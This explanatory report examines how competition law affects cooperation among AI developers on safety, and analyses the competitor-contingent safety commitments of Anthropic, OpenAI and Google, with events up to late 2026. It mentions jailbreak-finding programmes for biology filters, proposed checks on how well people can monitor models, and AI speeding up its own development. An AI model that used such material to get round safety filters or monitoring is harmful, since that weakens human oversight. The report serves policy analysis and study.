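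In their 2014 cybersecurity guidance, the two agencies explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Woodward said in September that the government was considering whether to update it for AI. Mondaq considers the guidance a useful template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, malicious uses and defensive techniques, but not for agreements about when to release a model.

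Most of the experts in the Chamber's November survey opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance instead. One argued that agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. Another pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also provides a safe harbour, a formal exemption that lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats and help each other against them without violating antitrust law. Congress has let the Act lapse twice since September 2025. It renewed the Act retroactively in February 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but a company sharing information during a lapse could not count on later protection.

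As of early December 2026, the Act will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

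This exemption concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them, so it covers some kinds of misuse better than others. A list of internet addresses behind a hacking campaign probably qualifies. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen fits less clearly, though a company could argue that the prompt defeats a security measure. A propagandist who pays for an account and asks for fake news articles probably isn't a cyber threat. A company that ranks hacking first therefore has clearer legal protection for sharing information about its main concern than one that ranks biology or propaganda first.

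The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would remove this difference by exempting information and assistance related to any "frontier model risk". Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit. To check abuse, the bill would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in 2026. That exemption does not seem to have become law.

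The joint research law only partly protects agreed delays from challenges under competition law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, if outsiders can review them. Companies would be safer if the law required them to delay, but the White House accord they signed in September is voluntary, so it probably doesn't give them that protection (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

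European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts joint research that meets certain conditions. According to the regulation, cooperation is most likely to produce progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A developer good at testing for biological threats and one good at testing for hacking fit this description well. However, competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, a limit that two of the largest developers might exceed.

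The EU's AI Act also makes some agreements unnecessary by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If two rivals both test for biological misuse because the Act requires it, they are doing so without any agreement between them.

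## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Competition law restricts agreements, so a company takes little legal risk when it promises on its own to match its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published statements that tie some of their safeguards to what other developers do. Anthropic calls its statements "competitor-contingent commitments".

These statements concern a more expensive kind of cooperation than sharing knowledge. A company gives up little by reporting a jailbreak, but it loses sales when it delays a model or runs a strict filter. The public gains much less from that sacrifice if misusers can switch to a careless rival.

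### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy described the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone.

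Anthropic argues that total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it says, the careless developers would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

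Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change: it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. RAND considers its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, currently impossible to achieve. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

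The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. GovAI found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could lower if other developers were careless. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will raise if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters because developers know little about each other's safeguards. If every company needs evidence about its rivals before it departs from its default, a lack of evidence keeps protection at the level where it started, whether high or low.

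The change affected protection against misuse less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. It has also set public goals that don't depend on what rivals do. One was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

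Stronger protection against well-funded groups became a recommendation. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach RAND's security level 4 itself, even for models that could help such a group design new biological weapons.

### Three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on competitors.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
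|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
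| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard would significantly reduce Anthropic's "prioritized risks", at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A model that could teach thousands of novices to grow a pathogen wouldn't qualify on that basis alone. The risk of dangerous misuse therefore can't trigger a promise to delay, but once the promise applies, Anthropic's safety argument has to cover misuse.

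The evidence will also be hard to get, especially about every competitor at once. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors and thinks each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three have them is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

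Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has several close competitors and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations that neither promise covers. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those companies and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report.

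### What OpenAI and Google say about their rivals

OpenAI's clause instead allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model that reaches one of OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and can then adjust its own safeguards only in that area of risk. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

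OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, with evidence that they are.

The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 misusers succeed if one developer blocks 90% of attempts and the other blocks 30%. If the stricter developer starts blocking only 60%, 82 succeed, a meaningful increase. But if the other developer blocks only 5%, the same change by the stricter one lets just one or two more succeed.

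The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If two companies adopted the clause and measured protection the same way, they couldn't both use it against each other, because only one can be more protective. But if they measured it differently, each could believe it was still the more protective one while both lowered their safeguards.

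OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever its safety advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't require a specific public acknowledgement when this changes a decision, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how much it matters.

Google's safety framework states more generally that some security measures benefit society much less unless other developers also adopt them. For example, even if Google protects its model weights perfectly, a thief can steal a similar model from a company that doesn't. Google presents such measures as recommendations for the industry and has said that its own adoption may depend on what others do. This leaves Google more freedom than OpenAI has under its clause, which lists conditions.

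Shared security rules could also make protecting model weights cheaper. Anthropic notes that companies bound by credible rules wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

### Whose ranking decides what counts as strong

Suppose a competitor's safeguards work very well against hackers but poorly against people who want biological weapons. A developer that ranks hacking as the top threat might consider those safeguards strong. Anthropic almost certainly would not, because it judges competitors against its own recommendations, which include thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for hacking.

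The answer also determines what Anthropic has to do. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protection or delay its own models if all of those competitors count as strong. The promise doesn't apply if even one falls short. A demanding standard for rivals therefore reduces Anthropic's own obligations, even if it adopted the standard for good reasons.

A competitor might have strong safeguards against biological misuse but weak ones against hacking. Anthropic's recommendations for highly capable models cover catastrophic harm by any user, which can include hacking. But Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for threats such as the destabilisation of global systems, so a competitor whose model could help criminals steal billions of dollars might still meet the recommendations.

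Even if every competitor passes, Anthropic has to compare "overall" protection, which means weighing one threat against another. In the invented figures below, company A ranks biology first and company B ranks hacking first, and each gives its main threat four times as much weight as the other threat.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse blocked | 95% | 85% |
| Hacking misuse blocked | 60% | 90% |
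| Overall score with A's weights | 88 | 86 |
| Overall score with B's weights | 67 | 89 |

Developers A and B have both measured the same safeguards honestly, but they rank threats differently. A therefore concludes that its protection already exceeds B's and that it has no reason to delay, while B concludes that A is far behind.

OpenAI's clause avoids this problem by treating each area separately, so OpenAI can't use another company's poor biology filter to justify a weaker hacking filter of its own. But OpenAI still decides which areas to track, and two companies may disagree about protection within one area, for example about whether refusing dual-use biology questions makes a model safer or just less useful.

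Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard depends most openly on its own ranking of threats, because it covers only the risks Anthropic prioritises. If OpenAI had a better biology classifier at the same cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. The promise probably wouldn't cover a better propaganda detector, since Anthropic's policy doesn't list that threat. It is harder to say whether it would cover a better filter against hackers, because Anthropic works hard on hacking but has no threshold for it.

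A competitor that explains how its classifier works and what it costs gives Anthropic the evidence that triggers this promise. If the competitor keeps those details secret, Anthropic may never have strong enough evidence to be obliged to act.

Anthropic warns that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. That would replace each company's ranking of threats with a common one, but those bodies would still have to choose it.

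### The case for conditional promises

A promise that a company won't keep can mislead people who rely on it. GovAI describes three choices for Anthropic. Anthropic could honor its promise to pause and fall behind. It could leave the promise in place and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. GovAI preferred the third choice, although its first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative.

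Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it along similar lines. As GovAI explains, a model that passed a high threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had passed. The company can more easily report high risk honestly if doing so doesn't automatically stop its work. Karnofsky also thought that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

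Conditional promises can also reduce the reward for carelessness. If a careful company stops and its customers move to a company with weak filters, misusers have as many opportunities as before and the careless company has more money. A promise to match other companies' protection removes part of that reward, because a company that improves its safeguards can expect Anthropic to accept similar costs. In Askell and colleagues' model, this gives rivals more reason to expect cooperation.

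However, as in Varian's model, two companies can both do little if each waits for the other. One company has to act first, and the others have to be able to verify that it did.

### The case against them

Almost every company can find a rival that is worse in some respect. This is particularly easy when companies rank threats differently, because each can point to the threat the other neglects. A company that prioritizes biological threats can accurately point out that its rival's biology filter is weak, while the rival can accurately point out that the first company's protection against hacking is weak.

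GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. It also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that people wouldn't react the same way to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified a release anyway. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so it considered the loss smaller than some critics did. It suggested promises that would be easy to keep and that Anthropic could still make unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

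In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises people relied on. He expected this to make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. That is a serious problem for conditional promises in particular, because a competitor will accept expensive safeguards in return for Anthropic's promise only if it believes Anthropic will keep it.

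On November 18, 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while the company told potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage.

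Anthropic's filing for investors gives the accusation some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this kind of AI. He also concludes that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic intended to slow down only if the whole industry did. On this reading, competitors' behaviour is a reason to go faster as well as to accept weaker safeguards.

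Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied directly to the statement. In October, Amodei had answered similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints included version 3. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, such as very strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these were costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

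Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible so that others copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI first. He finds that competitors become more interested in a practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. This is a plausible reason to act before others do, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that acting alone achieves little.

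### Whether any company has used these clauses

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked a clause that makes its safety promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's best opportunity to do so came in August, when it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and slowed its work without citing a rival's behaviour.

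Weeks earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a growing consensus that AI might need to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. OpenAI then slowed down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic didn't follow, and said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This shows that one company's restraint doesn't automatically lead another to hold back. It doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, because the companies had different models and different evidence.

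Anthropic's promises to delay became more relevant in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought this already met Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

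Anthropic apparently came to agree with Cotra. Techkoll reports that by November 10 Anthropic had changed its filing for investors from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. Techkoll also reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading. It is unclear which part, but it may have been the outside review that the policy requires when a risk report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

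Anthropic would be obliged to delay only if the threshold were met and it also had either clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up or strong evidence that every close competitor was careful. OpenAI is working towards its own automated AI researcher, so it would be hard for Anthropic to show that it had a clear lead.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei presented this as a voluntary step towards the law he wants, not as something the appendix required. The delay went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggested, but it is much easier to reverse than a promise to wait until the risk is contained.

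OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now wants promises like those in the two companies' frameworks to become widely mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a company proposal to require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open where the limit should be and how a developer would pass. A developer could meet that standard and still have a weak filter for biology or hacking.
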